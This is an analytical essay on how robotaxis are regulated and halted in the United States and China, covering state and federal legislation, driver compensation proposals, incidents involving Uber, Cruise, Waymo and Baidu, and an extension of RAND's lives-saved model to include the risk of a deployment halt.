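In California, state agencies decide whether robotaxis may operate, and cities can't ban them. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission let Waymo and Cruise charge for rides across San Francisco at all hours, despite objections from the city's fire and transport officials. In January 2026, ride-hailing drivers protested in San Francisco to demand tighter rules (Landymore). That August the commission still approved a large expansion of Waymo's service, which covers the Bay Area and Los Angeles and adds Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*).

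In November the state ordered Waymo to keep its cars off freeways, which limited what the company could do with that approval. But the order came from a different agency and was about construction zones, so it doesn't count as a victory for the drivers' campaign.

California's legislature sided with drivers and passed bills in 2023 and 2024 to require a human operator in heavy driverless trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. A 2024 bill to give cities more control over robotaxis also failed.

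Much of the difference between states comes from what happens if politicians do nothing. In New York and Massachusetts, robotaxis stay out until somebody changes the law, so opponents need only make a governor or a few legislators hesitate. California already has a procedure for approving the cars, so opponents have to persuade regulators to refuse approval or the governor to sign a new law. Opponents in Texas have even less power, because in 2017 the state took away its cities' authority to regulate driverless cars. The cars have therefore spread fastest in states where local opponents have the least legal power.

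### Could Congress override states and cities?

A federal law could take this advantage away from opponents in New York and Massachusetts. The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) would stop states and cities from banning the manufacture or sale of a driverless vehicle, or its introduction into interstate commerce, if the maker has prepared a safety case. A safety case is a documented argument that the vehicle does not pose an unreasonable risk. A House panel advanced the bill in February by 12 votes to 11. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, withdrew her support and voted no but still expected the parties to reach agreement, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026).

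The bill might not open New York to robotaxis as directly as some of its supporters hope. Its ban on local prohibitions covers making vehicles and bringing them to market, but does not mention taxi licences. According to Vital City, courts would have to decide whether the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission could still refuse to issue them. The bill would also stop states from requiring their own reports of serious crashes. In return, companies would have to report their mileage to the federal government every quarter, which would fill part of the gap that Teoh and colleagues complained about.

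Congress has made more progress on trucks. In May a different House committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill that includes national rules for driverless trucks and buses. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* describes the bill's override of state law as narrow. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reports that House leaders hoped to add the SELF DRIVE Act to the final transport package.

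By mid-November neither bill was law, and Congress had extended the existing transport law only until December 11 (Wilson, 2026, *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer*). After the Democrats won the House in the midterm elections, campaigners asked them to abandon the BUILD America Act. Rick Larsen, the likely new committee chair, replied that there was no time to start again (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). The truck rules could therefore survive, but it is much less clear whether Congress will override local bans on robotaxis.

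### What each side argues

In a 2024 survey by New York's Taxi and Limousine Commission, cited by Vital City, 81 percent of for-hire drivers worked at least 32 hours a week and 80 percent had no other income. About nine in ten are immigrants. Bhairavi Desai, who leads the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, told Nessen that Uber had threatened drivers' working conditions, but that robotaxis threatened "the idea of this job at all". She also argues that companies that arrive before the rules are written will end up shaping them. This case for taking time doesn't depend on the cars being dangerous.

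Many people who don't drive for a living share these worries, so drivers may find sympathy well beyond their own trade. The transport researcher Behram Wali studied Pew's 2021 survey and linked attitudes to driverless cars with fears about jobs and inequality. But the survey questioned people only once, and those who already dislike the cars may be readier to agree that they will cause all kinds of harm. The study doesn't show that protecting drivers' incomes would make the public more willing to ride in driverless cars.

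City officials object that they can't control the driverless cars on their streets. San Francisco's leaders took their complaints to Washington in July 2026, after robotaxis had worsened traffic jams on the Fourth of July and malfunctioned during a power cut (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*). They backed a bill by Kevin Mullin, a local congressman, that would set national standards for how the cars behave around emergency crews (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*). Mullin was also responding to cars that had delayed emergency responders and driven into construction zones (Maxwell, 2026, *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*). Crash figures don't resolve this complaint, because they may leave out a stalled car that blocks a fire engine,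 even though someone waiting for help could die.

Transit and climate advocates fear that cheap rides will put more cars on the road and draw passengers away from buses and trains. Ride-hailing provides some evidence for this. In a 2017 survey of seven American metropolitan areas, researchers at the University of California, Davis, found that without ride-hailing, people would have walked, cycled, taken transit or stayed at home for 49 to 61 percent of those trips. Robotaxis also drive some miles empty. The Hunter College report estimated that Waymo's cars in California drive almost 15 percent more empty miles per passenger mile than Ubers in New York, though differences between the cities may explain some of the gap.

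How robotaxis affect transit depends on where they operate. Waymo tested in the part of New York with the best subway service, but 43 percent of people in the outer boroughs live beyond a reasonable walk of the subway. Vital City suggests that the city license robotaxis for those areas first and offer discounts on rides to stations. The Hunter College report recommends limiting robotaxis in commercial districts with good transit.

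The National Federation of the Blind's *Letter to Senate Commerce, Science, and Technology Committee leaders* (2026) urgently asks for national rules. Blind people can't drive ordinary cars, and ride-hailing drivers sometimes refuse passengers with guide dogs, which can't happen without a driver. For them, a delay means more years of depending on other people. Wheelchair users have less to gain so far, because Waymo's standard cars can't carry people who must stay in a powered wheelchair.

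Safety advocates are on both sides. Mothers Against Drunk Driving has worked with Waymo for years, but street safety groups in New York were sceptical of Hochul's plan, and the critics whom Wilson cites think the BUILD America Act would allow a rapid rollout of untested vehicles. A group can believe Waymo's record and still want proof from every other company. Waymo argues that its safety is already proven and that keeping its cars out denies people a better way to travel.

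Vandals have also attacked the cars but have won nothing by it, and their motives are often unclear. A crowd burned a Waymo in San Francisco's Chinatown in February 2024 during Lunar New Year celebrations. In June 2025, people burned several more in Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. Neither crowd was asking for a change in the rules on driverless cars, so the fires are weak evidence of how many people want such a change.

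### Have robotaxis reduced drivers' pay?

The Atlanta drivers who blame robotaxis for lower pay also report fewer fares and longer waits since Waymo's service began there in June 2025. Their union told the news site Axios, Landymore's source, that it had no hard data and relied on complaints and on screenshots of earnings that drivers share in a group chat. The drivers may be right, but those whose pay has fallen are more likely to post about it, and Uber can change what it pays at any time for reasons unrelated to robotaxis.

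Nationally, robotaxis are still too few to have taken much work from drivers. New York's taxis and ride-hailing cars make about 856,000 trips a day, or 6 million a week, twelve times as many as Waymo makes in the whole country. But Waymo operates in only a few cities, so drivers there could be losing a lot of work.

Passengers have so far chosen robotaxis despite higher fares. In spring 2025 the price-comparison company Obi found that an average Waymo ride in San Francisco cost about $20, compared with about $16 for Uber and $14 for Lyft. Drivers were losing passengers who would pay extra for a robotaxi and might otherwise have chosen the more expensive human-driven rides. If robotaxi fares fall below Uber's, robotaxi companies could take far more of the market, and drivers could lose much more business than they have so far.

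A fair test would compare how drivers' hourly earnings change after robotaxis arrive with how they change in similar cities that have none. New York would be a good place for this test because it publishes what drivers earn on each app trip, but it has kept robotaxis out.

### Fees, compensation and human operators

The Atlanta union wants a fee of 50 cents to $1 on every robotaxi ride, to pay for job training and other help for drivers. The fee resembles the payments that American record companies agreed to make to a musicians' fund in the 1940s. The union also wants to keep robotaxis from picking up passengers at the airport, where drivers have long found reliable work.

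A small fee on each robotaxi trip would raise useful sums, but not enough to replace drivers' incomes. Suppose robotaxis took a tenth of New York's app trips, or about 64,000 a day, and displaced a tenth of the city's roughly 80,000 app drivers. A $1 fee would raise about $23 million a year, or $2,900 for each of the 8,000 displaced drivers. Beraja and Zorzi calculated that paying displaced workers $20,000 each would help them as much as the best slowdown in automation. The fee would take almost seven years to raise that much.

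Massachusetts has tried something similar for taxis. From 2017 it charged 20 cents on each ride-hailing trip, and for several years it set aside 5 cents of that to help taxi businesses adapt. People took about 65 million of these trips in the first year, so the taxi share came to only about $3 million, and the taxi trade kept shrinking.

The New York Times reported that in late 2025 Waymo also proposed a $20 million fund for displaced workers if Governor Hochul legalised robotaxis. Vital City calculates that this would be a single payment of $111 for each of the city's 180,000 or so licensed drivers. The offer is less meagre than that sounds, because not every driver would lose work, but the fund would not have grown with the fleet. Hochul's proposed $1 million fee included no promise of compensation for drivers.

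In Australia, the state of Victoria paid much more when it opened its taxi market to ride-hailing. It cancelled the old taxi licences and gave owners A$100,000 for the first and A$50,000 for each of up to three more. From July 2018 it collected A$1 on every trip. Ride-hailing stayed legal and kept growing. But licences had once sold for several times what the state paid, and drivers who only rented their cabs got nothing from the licence payments. Thousands of taxi owners and drivers across Australia sued Uber, which agreed in 2024 to pay them A$272 million.

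Retraining has worked better than its reputation suggests, at least for people who lost jobs to imports. The economist Benjamin Hyman compared Americans accepted into the federal retraining programme for these workers with similar people who were turned down. Over ten years, those in the programme earned about $50,000 more. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022. The BUILD America Act would fund training for professional drivers and mechanics, but only for work with trucks and other commercial vehicles. Robotaxi depots also need cleaners, mechanics and remote staff, and Vital City proposes offering those jobs to displaced drivers first. There will be fewer of these jobs than there were driving jobs, because otherwise the companies would save little by removing the driver.

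Requiring a human operator protects driving jobs most directly, but it also removes most of the savings that make robotaxis attractive to companies. Outside of testing, such a rule works much like a ban. The BUILD America Act is narrower and would require a person on board driverless school buses and driverless trucks carrying hazardous materials. A school bus needs someone to look after the children even when it drives itself, so the job there has a purpose beyond keeping a driver employed.

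New York's city council is considering a way to give some drivers a share of the gains. Vital City recommends requiring a taxi medallion for each robotaxi and issuing no new medallions, an approach similar to a bill by council member Gale Brewer. Companies would have to buy or lease medallions from current holders, so their payments would grow with their fleets. The limited supply would also cap the number of robotaxis. Cab drivers who own medallions would then have a reason to want more robotaxis, but many medallions now belong to fleets and lenders. The city's app drivers, such as those who drive for Uber, have no medallions, so they would have as much reason as before to keep robotaxis out.

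## What happens to deployment after a visible failure?

In New York, taxi drivers and their allies helped keep robotaxis out before any company had opened a service. Where driverless cars are already running, a halt usually follows a visible failure, such as a death or a street blocked by stalled cars. Some halts lasted a few weeks and applied to one type of road, and one became permanent. The length of a halt has had little to do with how badly anyone was hurt.

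| Failure | Harm | Who acted | What stopped | How long | Other companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, March 2018 | One pedestrian killed | Uber, then Arizona's governor | All of Uber's road tests | Nine months; for good in Arizona | Toyota and Nvidia paused tests |
| Cruise, San Francisco, October 2023 | One pedestrian badly injured | California's DMV, then Cruise | Driverless cars in California, then nationwide | For good | Waymo carried on |
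| Waymo, Santa Monica, January 2026 | One child slightly injured | Federal investigators | Nothing | No halt | No effect |
| Baidu, Wuhan, March 2026 | Passengers stranded in traffic | National and city authorities | Baidu's Wuhan service; new permits nationwide | New permits resumed in some cities by July | No new permits, but existing services carried on |
| Waymo, freeways, May 2026 | Frightened passengers | Waymo | Freeway rides in all markets | About ten weeks | No effect |
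| Waymo, freeways, November 2026 | No injuries reported | California's DMV, then Waymo | Freeway rides in California, then in all markets | No fix by the end of November | No effect |

### Uber's fatal crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and the backup driver had been looking at her phone.

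The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major accidents in the United States, found that the car's sensors had picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software labelled her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time it changed the label, it discarded her earlier movements, so it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians away from crosswalks. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while the computer was driving, and a few months earlier it had cut the staff in each car from two to one.

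Uber stopped all its road tests the next day. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had welcomed the company to the state, but eight days after the crash he suspended its permission to test there, and Uber never resumed testing in Arizona. In December 2018 it went back on the road in Pittsburgh, with two employees in each car and a top speed of 25 miles an hour. Two years later it handed the division to a smaller company, Aurora. The division had been losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which was probably a bigger reason for giving it up than the crash.

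After the crash, Toyota and Nvidia paused their tests, and Boston asked a local start-up to do the same. Waymo was testing in the next suburb over from the crash, but it kept going and opened a paid service there that December. The crash made people across the country more afraid of self-driving cars, but it hardly delayed Waymo, which now leads the industry.

### Cruise and the video

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi and fled. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car, after which it was programmed to pull over. As it did so, it dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. She survived with severe injuries. A human driver might have hit her too, but most would have got out to look before moving the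 car.

Cruise met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. The department said Cruise showed them video only up to the first stop, and that they learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, later found that staff had tried to play the full video at several meetings with officials, sometimes over a bad internet connection, but had not mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators more than any plan to deceive. But Cruise also left the dragging out of a written report to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, and in 2024 it admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report.

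On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate driverless cars. It said the cars were not safe enough for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars in every other city. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December the company dismissed about 900 people, roughly a quarter of its staff. By mid-2024 it was testing again in Phoenix and Dallas with people at the wheel, but General Motors stopped paying for robotaxis that December.

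*What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) uses Cruise as an example of how quickly one incident can derail a business. The example is fair, but Cruise was already in trouble. In August 2023, a week after California let it charge for rides across San Francisco at all hours, one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and the DMV got it to halve its fleet. Cruise was also losing more than $2 billion a year. When General Motors gave up on Cruise, it cited the time and money needed to expand in a crowded market. If Cruise had been more candid, it might have got its permits back within months, but it might still have closed.

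Waymo kept its permits after Cruise's were suspended. In March 2024, just over four months after the suspension, California allowed Waymo to expand its paid service to Los Angeles.

### Waymo's cars near schools

On January 23, 2026, a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica during drop-off. By Waymo's account, its car braked from about 17 miles an hour to less than 6 before hitting the child, who had minor injuries. The company contacted NHTSA the same day. It later said that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour.

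NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been careful enough, given the children, the crossing guard and the double-parked cars around it. Waymo's estimate doesn't settle that, because it starts from the speed the car was already going. A cautious driver might have been driving at 10 miles an hour on that street at that time of day. Waymo kept carrying passengers during the investigation.

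A different problem near schools has lasted longer. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its cars because some had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop sign was still out (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall fix had worked (Chen, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, 2026). The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that 2,895 cars are involved and that most of the known incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for finishing the fix's installation.

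In 2025, Austin's school district asked Waymo to pause service during school-run hours, which would have been a narrow way to deal with the problem. Waymo declined, and under Texas law no local authority could require it to pause.

### The outage in Wuhan

On March 31, 2026, about 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped on the streets of Wuhan. Some passengers were stuck in fast-moving traffic, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). Local police said the likely cause was a system fault.

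China's industry ministry and two other national agencies called in officials from cities with robotaxis and told them to review their programmes. The government also stopped issuing new permits, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. Without new permits, no company could add cars, start a test project or enter another city. The authorities suspended Baidu's service in Wuhan during their investigation. Its rivals Pony.ai and WeRide said their existing services were running normally.

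By July some cities were issuing permits again. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review* reports that Momenta, a Chinese developer of driving software, received one of the first, for trials in Shenzhen. So the freeze lasted at most about three months in those cities. A company that had been doubling its fleet every year would have ended a three-month freeze with about 16 percent fewer cars than without it.

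Semafor calls the San Francisco power cut of December 2025 less dramatic than the outage, but the power cut stalled about fifteen times as many cars. California did not freeze permits, and eight months later it approved a large expansion of Waymo's service. The responses may have differed partly because a company has a better excuse when a whole city loses power than when its own system fails. Politics may also have played a part, as The Star reports that Beijing was weighing public anger about jobs lost to AI as well.

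### Waymo's year on the freeway

Waymo began selling freeway rides in California in November 2025. In April 2026 its cars drove past signs for closed ramps in Phoenix and into construction zones, once on April 11 and five times on April 19. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved the way its cars handled closures. Then, on May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between traffic cones into active construction lanes. One passenger posted that the car had gone through cones, swerved around trucks and sped away from the police. The passenger "felt utterly helpless", according to *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026).

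NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's own account, gives two causes. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and sometimes it gave more weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway than to staying out of the zone. In the second case, a car might swerve through a row of cones to avoid a truck.

Waymo restricted freeway driving on May 19, stopped freeway rides nationwide and recalled 3,871 cars. The recall was a software update that made the cars better at recognising construction zones, gave those zones a higher priority and slowed a car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had driven into a zone. Every affected car had the update by June 29.

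Waymo told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway operations on June 25, but on July 29 Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, still described the return as just starting. The company may have driven without public passengers in the intervening weeks. It then brought public rides back gradually.

The fix did not work well enough. Waymo counted eight more incidents involving closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On November 5, three cars drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo drove onto the shoulder while trying to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. A video of this spread widely. Three more closed-lane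 incidents followed on November 9. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of them.

*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that on November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's cars from freeways, under both the company's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit. The department cited an "imminent hazard", by which it meant that the cars kept entering zones where people were working. A spokesperson told KQED, for *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that this continued even after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents.

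The order became public on November 17. By then Waymo had also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority, to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto (2026), *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It had offered freeway rides only in those three cities, the Bay Area and Los Angeles (Aguilar Prieto (2026), *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The cars could still use ordinary streets everywhere, and Waymo continued to test on freeways with specialists at the wheel.

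On November 20 Waymo announced two recalls (Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026)). Rivers puts the number of cars at 4,488, apparently the whole fleet. One recall was for the closed lanes, and the other was for cars that stopped at a police officer's hand signal but didn't stay stopped, a fault Waymo had corrected before it filed the papers. At the end of November its only remedy for the closed lanes was still to keep the cars off freeways. The DMV has set no date for their return, and Waymo must first show that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

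Potter reports that Waymo described the November events as "largely isolated incidents". That is hard to accept, because eleven closed-lane incidents occurred in 40 days, a few months after a recall for the same problem.

Waymo's excellent crash record doesn't contradict the DMV either. The published comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, and crash statistics don't count a car that drives through a work crew without touching anyone. Crashes in American work zones killed about 900 people in 2023, most of them drivers and passengers. Nobody has a good benchmark for how often human drivers enter closed lanes, so Waymo's cars may or may not do it more often. But it is a bad sign that three cars made the same mistake in the same closure, because it suggests that a fourth would have done the same.

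### How staged permits allow a partial halt

California could take Waymo off one type of road because of how it grants permission. The DMV decides whether a company's cars may drive on public roads. It has separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment (offering the cars to the public). The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. According to the CPUC's *Staff Review and Disposition* (2026), a company must get its DMV permits before it can carry people for free, and only after that can it apply to charge them.

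A deployment permit also covers only certain conditions, called the operational design domain. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) lists the types of road and the areas in which its cars may drive. In November the DMV was able to remove freeways from the permit without changing the rest. In 2023 it went further with Cruise and suspended both driverless permits, but Cruise kept its permit to test with a driver. Neither action affected other companies, because each holds its own permits.

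Arizona had no comparable set of steps for cars with a backup driver in 2018. The governor barred Uber from testing altogether.

In China, cities issue the permits under national guidelines from 2021. A company generally starts with a safety driver at the wheel, then carries passengers, and later moves the safety driver to another seat or out of the car. It needs further permission to charge for rides. The permits also limit how many cars a company can use and where. When Baidu first got permission in 2022 to sell rides in Wuhan with no employee in the car, it could run five cars, in the daytime, within an area of 13 square kilometres.

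In April 2026 the national government could stop the whole industry from growing without taking any working cars off the road, because each addition needs a new permit. The authorities dealt with Baidu's cars in Wuhan separately. China is also preparing a mandatory national safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars, which was going through approval in July, according to *US eyes looser robotaxi rules as China sets national standard* (Huang, 2026).

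Staged permits slow deployment. The DMV approved a much larger area for Waymo in California on November 21, 2025. Waymo then had to ask the commission, in its *Advice Letter 0004*, to approve its updated passenger safety plan. The commission approved it on August 14, 2026, almost nine months after the DMV's decision. Waymo had told CBS News that it would welcome its first San Diego riders in mid-2026.

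A partial halt also works only when the fault is limited to conditions that a permit can exclude. Regulators can keep cars off freeways, or out of an area during a fire. Under rules the DMV introduced this year, local emergency officials can declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave, and a company whose cars ignore it may have its permit restricted or suspended (Sierra Daily News). But Uber's software could not handle a person crossing the road away from a crosswalk, which can happen on almost any street, so the only safe response to a fault like that is a complete halt.

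### What makes a halt long?

Officials seem to care more about what a failure reveals about the car than about how much harm it causes, much as Slovic's research on accidents would suggest. Herzberg's death led to a long halt for Uber, but two fatal crashes have involved Waymo's driverless cars since the start of 2025 without any halt, apparently because other people caused them. Deployment also continued after the child was hurt in Santa Monica. Yet Waymo lost its freeway service across the country because of the November freeway incidents, which hurt nobody. The officials' approach is reasonable, since it was partly luck that no worker was standing in the way at Burlingame.

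Cruise is the only company among these that a regulator accused of hiding something, and its driverless cars are the only ones that never returned in any form. Regulators rely mostly on a company's own data and video, so a regulator that has been misled can't easily check that the next fix works. This probably made a difference. But the DMV gave the safety of the cars as a separate reason for its order, and General Motors, not the DMV, made the halt permanent.

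Repeated incidents after a promised fix seem to have mattered a good deal on the freeways. Waymo stopped the rides itself in May and decided when to resume them, but in November the state stepped in, and Waymo can no longer decide alone when its cars go back. The school bus incidents are a counterexample, because they also continued after a recall, yet Waymo was still operating near schools a year later. NHTSA can investigate and force a recall, but it doesn't issue the permits that let robotaxis operate, so it has no quick and narrow way to restrict them. The DMV was able to act within a week of the Burlingame incident because it could amend Waymo's permit.

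Judging by the outages in San Francisco and Wuhan, the scale of a failure predicts what happens to deployment no better than the harm it causes does. But the same fault does produce more incidents, and more videos of them, in a larger fleet.

All of this is partly guesswork. Harm, candour, repetition and scale can combine in 16 ways even if each is treated as a yes-or-no factor, but there are only six cases. The cases also aren't independent, because half involve Waymo, two involve the same fault, and California's officials in 2026 remembered Cruise. Choosing different cases could change the pattern too, since failures that lead to nothing are easily forgotten. There hasn't been a fatal crash that was clearly the fault of a Waymo car, and we would learn more about this from one than from everything since 2018.

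### Safety response or backlash?

An official restriction can count as a backlash and still be justified. One test is whether it fits the fault and whether the company can end it by correcting the fault. California's freeway order largely meets both criteria, because it covers the roads where the problem occurred and the DMV has said what Waymo must demonstrate. Its weakness is that the DMV has not said how much evidence would be enough. If Waymo produces a fix that works and the restriction stays for another year, it will look much more like a backlash.

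The suspension of Cruise was broader, but so was the problem, because the DMV no longer trusted what the company told it. Uber's halt is easy to defend too, because the company had put a car on public roads that was not designed to expect pedestrians in places where they often cross.

China's freeze of April 2026 is harder to classify. Pony.ai and WeRide lost the chance to expand because Baidu's cars had stalled in Wuhan, though their own cars had not. But any robotaxi that depends on a central system could fail in a similar way, and a short pause in growth while cities check for this is a mild precaution.

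An earlier Chinese freeze is the clearest case of backlash, and the only halt here that plainly fits the claim that a rollout can move faster than the public will accept. In 2024 people in Wuhan protested against Baidu's robotaxis because they feared for taxi drivers' jobs. Regulators stopped approving permits late that year to calm the protesters, according to The Star, and started again in early 2025. Baidu had no fault to correct, so it could only wait. The freeze lasted several months, and two years later Baidu was still the largest robotaxi operator in China.

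The other halts seem to have resulted from a different kind of haste. Uber took the second employee out of its cars before the software was ready for ordinary pedestrians. Waymo put passengers back on freeways about ten weeks after the May incidents, with an update that did not solve the problem. A few more months of driving with specialists at the wheel might have revealed this before the highway patrol did. Both companies went ahead before they had enough evidence of safety, a mistake they could have made even with 50 cars and strong public support.

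## Could a faster rollout cost more lives than it saves?

A faster rollout could lead to more deaths overall if it provoked a long enough halt. Suppose a company adds safe driverless cars so quickly that voters or officials turn against them and keep them off the roads for twenty years. Far more people could die in those years than the company had saved by hurrying. But people also die while a slower rollout delays safer cars, even if a faster one would never have provoked a halt. The better pace therefore depends on how likely a halt is, how long it would last, and how much going slower would reduce the risk.

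The best-known estimate of the lives lost to delay comes from RAND, the research institute whose conclusions Barkenbus disputed in 2018. Its researchers calculated how many lives an early introduction would save, but did not account for the chance that the rollout would be halted.

### What RAND calculated

Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe a model that estimates road deaths for each year in a future with driverless cars and in one without them. Users supply the assumptions. They choose how fast driving would grow anyway, how much safer ordinary cars would become, when driverless cars would arrive and how widely they would spread, and how much extra travel they would cause. They also choose how safe the driverless cars are at first, how quickly they improve, and how far companies can upgrade cars already on the road. In simplified form,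 the calculation for each year is

deaths = human-driven miles × human death rate + driverless miles × driverless death rate

Suppose 37,000 people a year would die if humans did all the driving. Driverless cars that are 10 percent safer and do 1 percent of the driving would save 37 lives a year. Cars that are 90 percent safer and do 80 percent of the driving would save more than 26,000. Nearly all the benefit comes once the cars are common, so their safety in the first few years matters much less than how soon they spread.

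Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios. They compared a rule that allows driverless cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with rules that wait until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. The early rule saved more lives over 15 years in nearly all conditions and over 30 years in all of them, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) illustrates this with two scenarios:

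| | Early introduction | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at first | 10% safer than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Cars do 80% of driving | After 40 years, in 2060 | After 30 years, in 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The early cars improve until they are about 90 percent safer in 2035. Buyers adopt the later cars faster, but this makes up for only ten of the twenty lost years. The difference is 520,000 lives, or an average of 26,000 per year of delay.

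The finding that early introduction always saved more lives in the long run is less impressive than it sounds, because the comparisons assume the cars are safer than human drivers from the start and leave out the chance that a crash stops them from spreading. Extra travel can also cancel out a small safety advantage, as Litman (2018) pointed out in *Autonomous Vehicle Reality*. If the cars crash 10 percent less per mile but people travel 12 percent more, total crashes rise slightly. Kalra and Groves let users include extra travel, but they don't predict how much there will be or how fast the cars will spread. Russ Martin, a road safety official at the Governors Highway Safety Association, called their analysis "deeply speculative" in an interview with Medical Xpress (2017).

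Kalra also had a family tie to the industry. Her husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, and had earlier been a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor the companies had influenced the report. The tie would matter more if the result depended on private data, but anyone can rerun the model with other assumptions.

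### How the example compares with events

Americans could not buy a driverless car in 2020, the year such cars begin to spread in RAND's early scenario, and robotaxis have spread slowly since. Waymo's cars now account for about one in every 16,000 miles driven in the United States. Even in San Francisco, where they are most common, 2,907 people were hurt in traffic in 2025, compared with 2,896 in 2023, according to The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*. The article also cites an S&P Global Mobility forecast that driverless vehicles will make up only 0.5 percent of the American market, or about 85,000 vehicles, by 2035.

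Safety has improved much faster than adoption. By Waymo's count, its cars have had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance, more than 270 million driverless miles. Americans together drive that far in about 45 minutes. Kalra and Groves argued for releasing self-driving cars early in large part because they expected the cars to improve mainly by driving many miles on many kinds of road. Waymo, however, has made its cars much safer than human drivers with a small fleet.

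Waymo no longer faces RAND's choice between slightly safer cars now and nearly perfect ones in twenty years, because its cars already injure far fewer people than human drivers do. The question for Waymo is how quickly to add more of them. RAND's choice still matters for a company whose cars are only a little safer than human drivers, or whose record nobody else can check.

RAND's figure of 26,000 lives lost for each year of delay is probably too high for today's conditions. In its early scenario, road deaths would have risen with demand for travel if humans had kept doing all the driving. But 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, slightly fewer than in 2016. If ordinary driving keeps getting safer, driverless cars could prevent fewer deaths than RAND estimated.

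### Adding the chance of a halt

Kalra and Groves knew their calculation was incomplete. Kalra told RAND's own writers that a major backlash against even a relatively safe car "could grind the industry to a halt", and that this might cause more deaths than anything else. She thought the best time to introduce the cars was probably after they became better than average but before they were nearly perfect. Said (2017), in *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*, reported that Groves thought the technology might go "on ice for 20 years" if the public was unprepared for the first deaths.

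To include this risk, we need to compare what a slower pace gains with what it costs. Going slower saves lives on balance if

(chance of a halt at the fast pace − chance of a halt at the slow pace) × lives a halt would cost > lives lost by going slower

In RAND's two scenarios, introducing self-driving cars early saves 1.1 million lives and waiting until 2040 saves 580,000. If early introduction could provoke a permanent ban before the cars saved anyone, and waiting carried no such risk, waiting would save more lives on average only if the chance of a ban were above 1 − 580/1,100, or about 47 percent. The threshold would be higher if the later cars could also be banned, or if the early ones saved some lives before a ban.

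A mild slowdown is much easier to justify. Suppose a halt would keep the cars away for twenty years, as Groves feared, and lead to 520,000 more deaths. Delaying the cars' spread by one year would lead to about 26,000. Since 26,000 is 5 percent of 520,000, the slowdown saves more lives than it loses if it cuts the chance of a halt by more than 5 percentage points, for example from 10 percent to 4. If the chance was only 4 percent to begin with, the slowdown would lose more lives than it saves even if it removed the risk completely.

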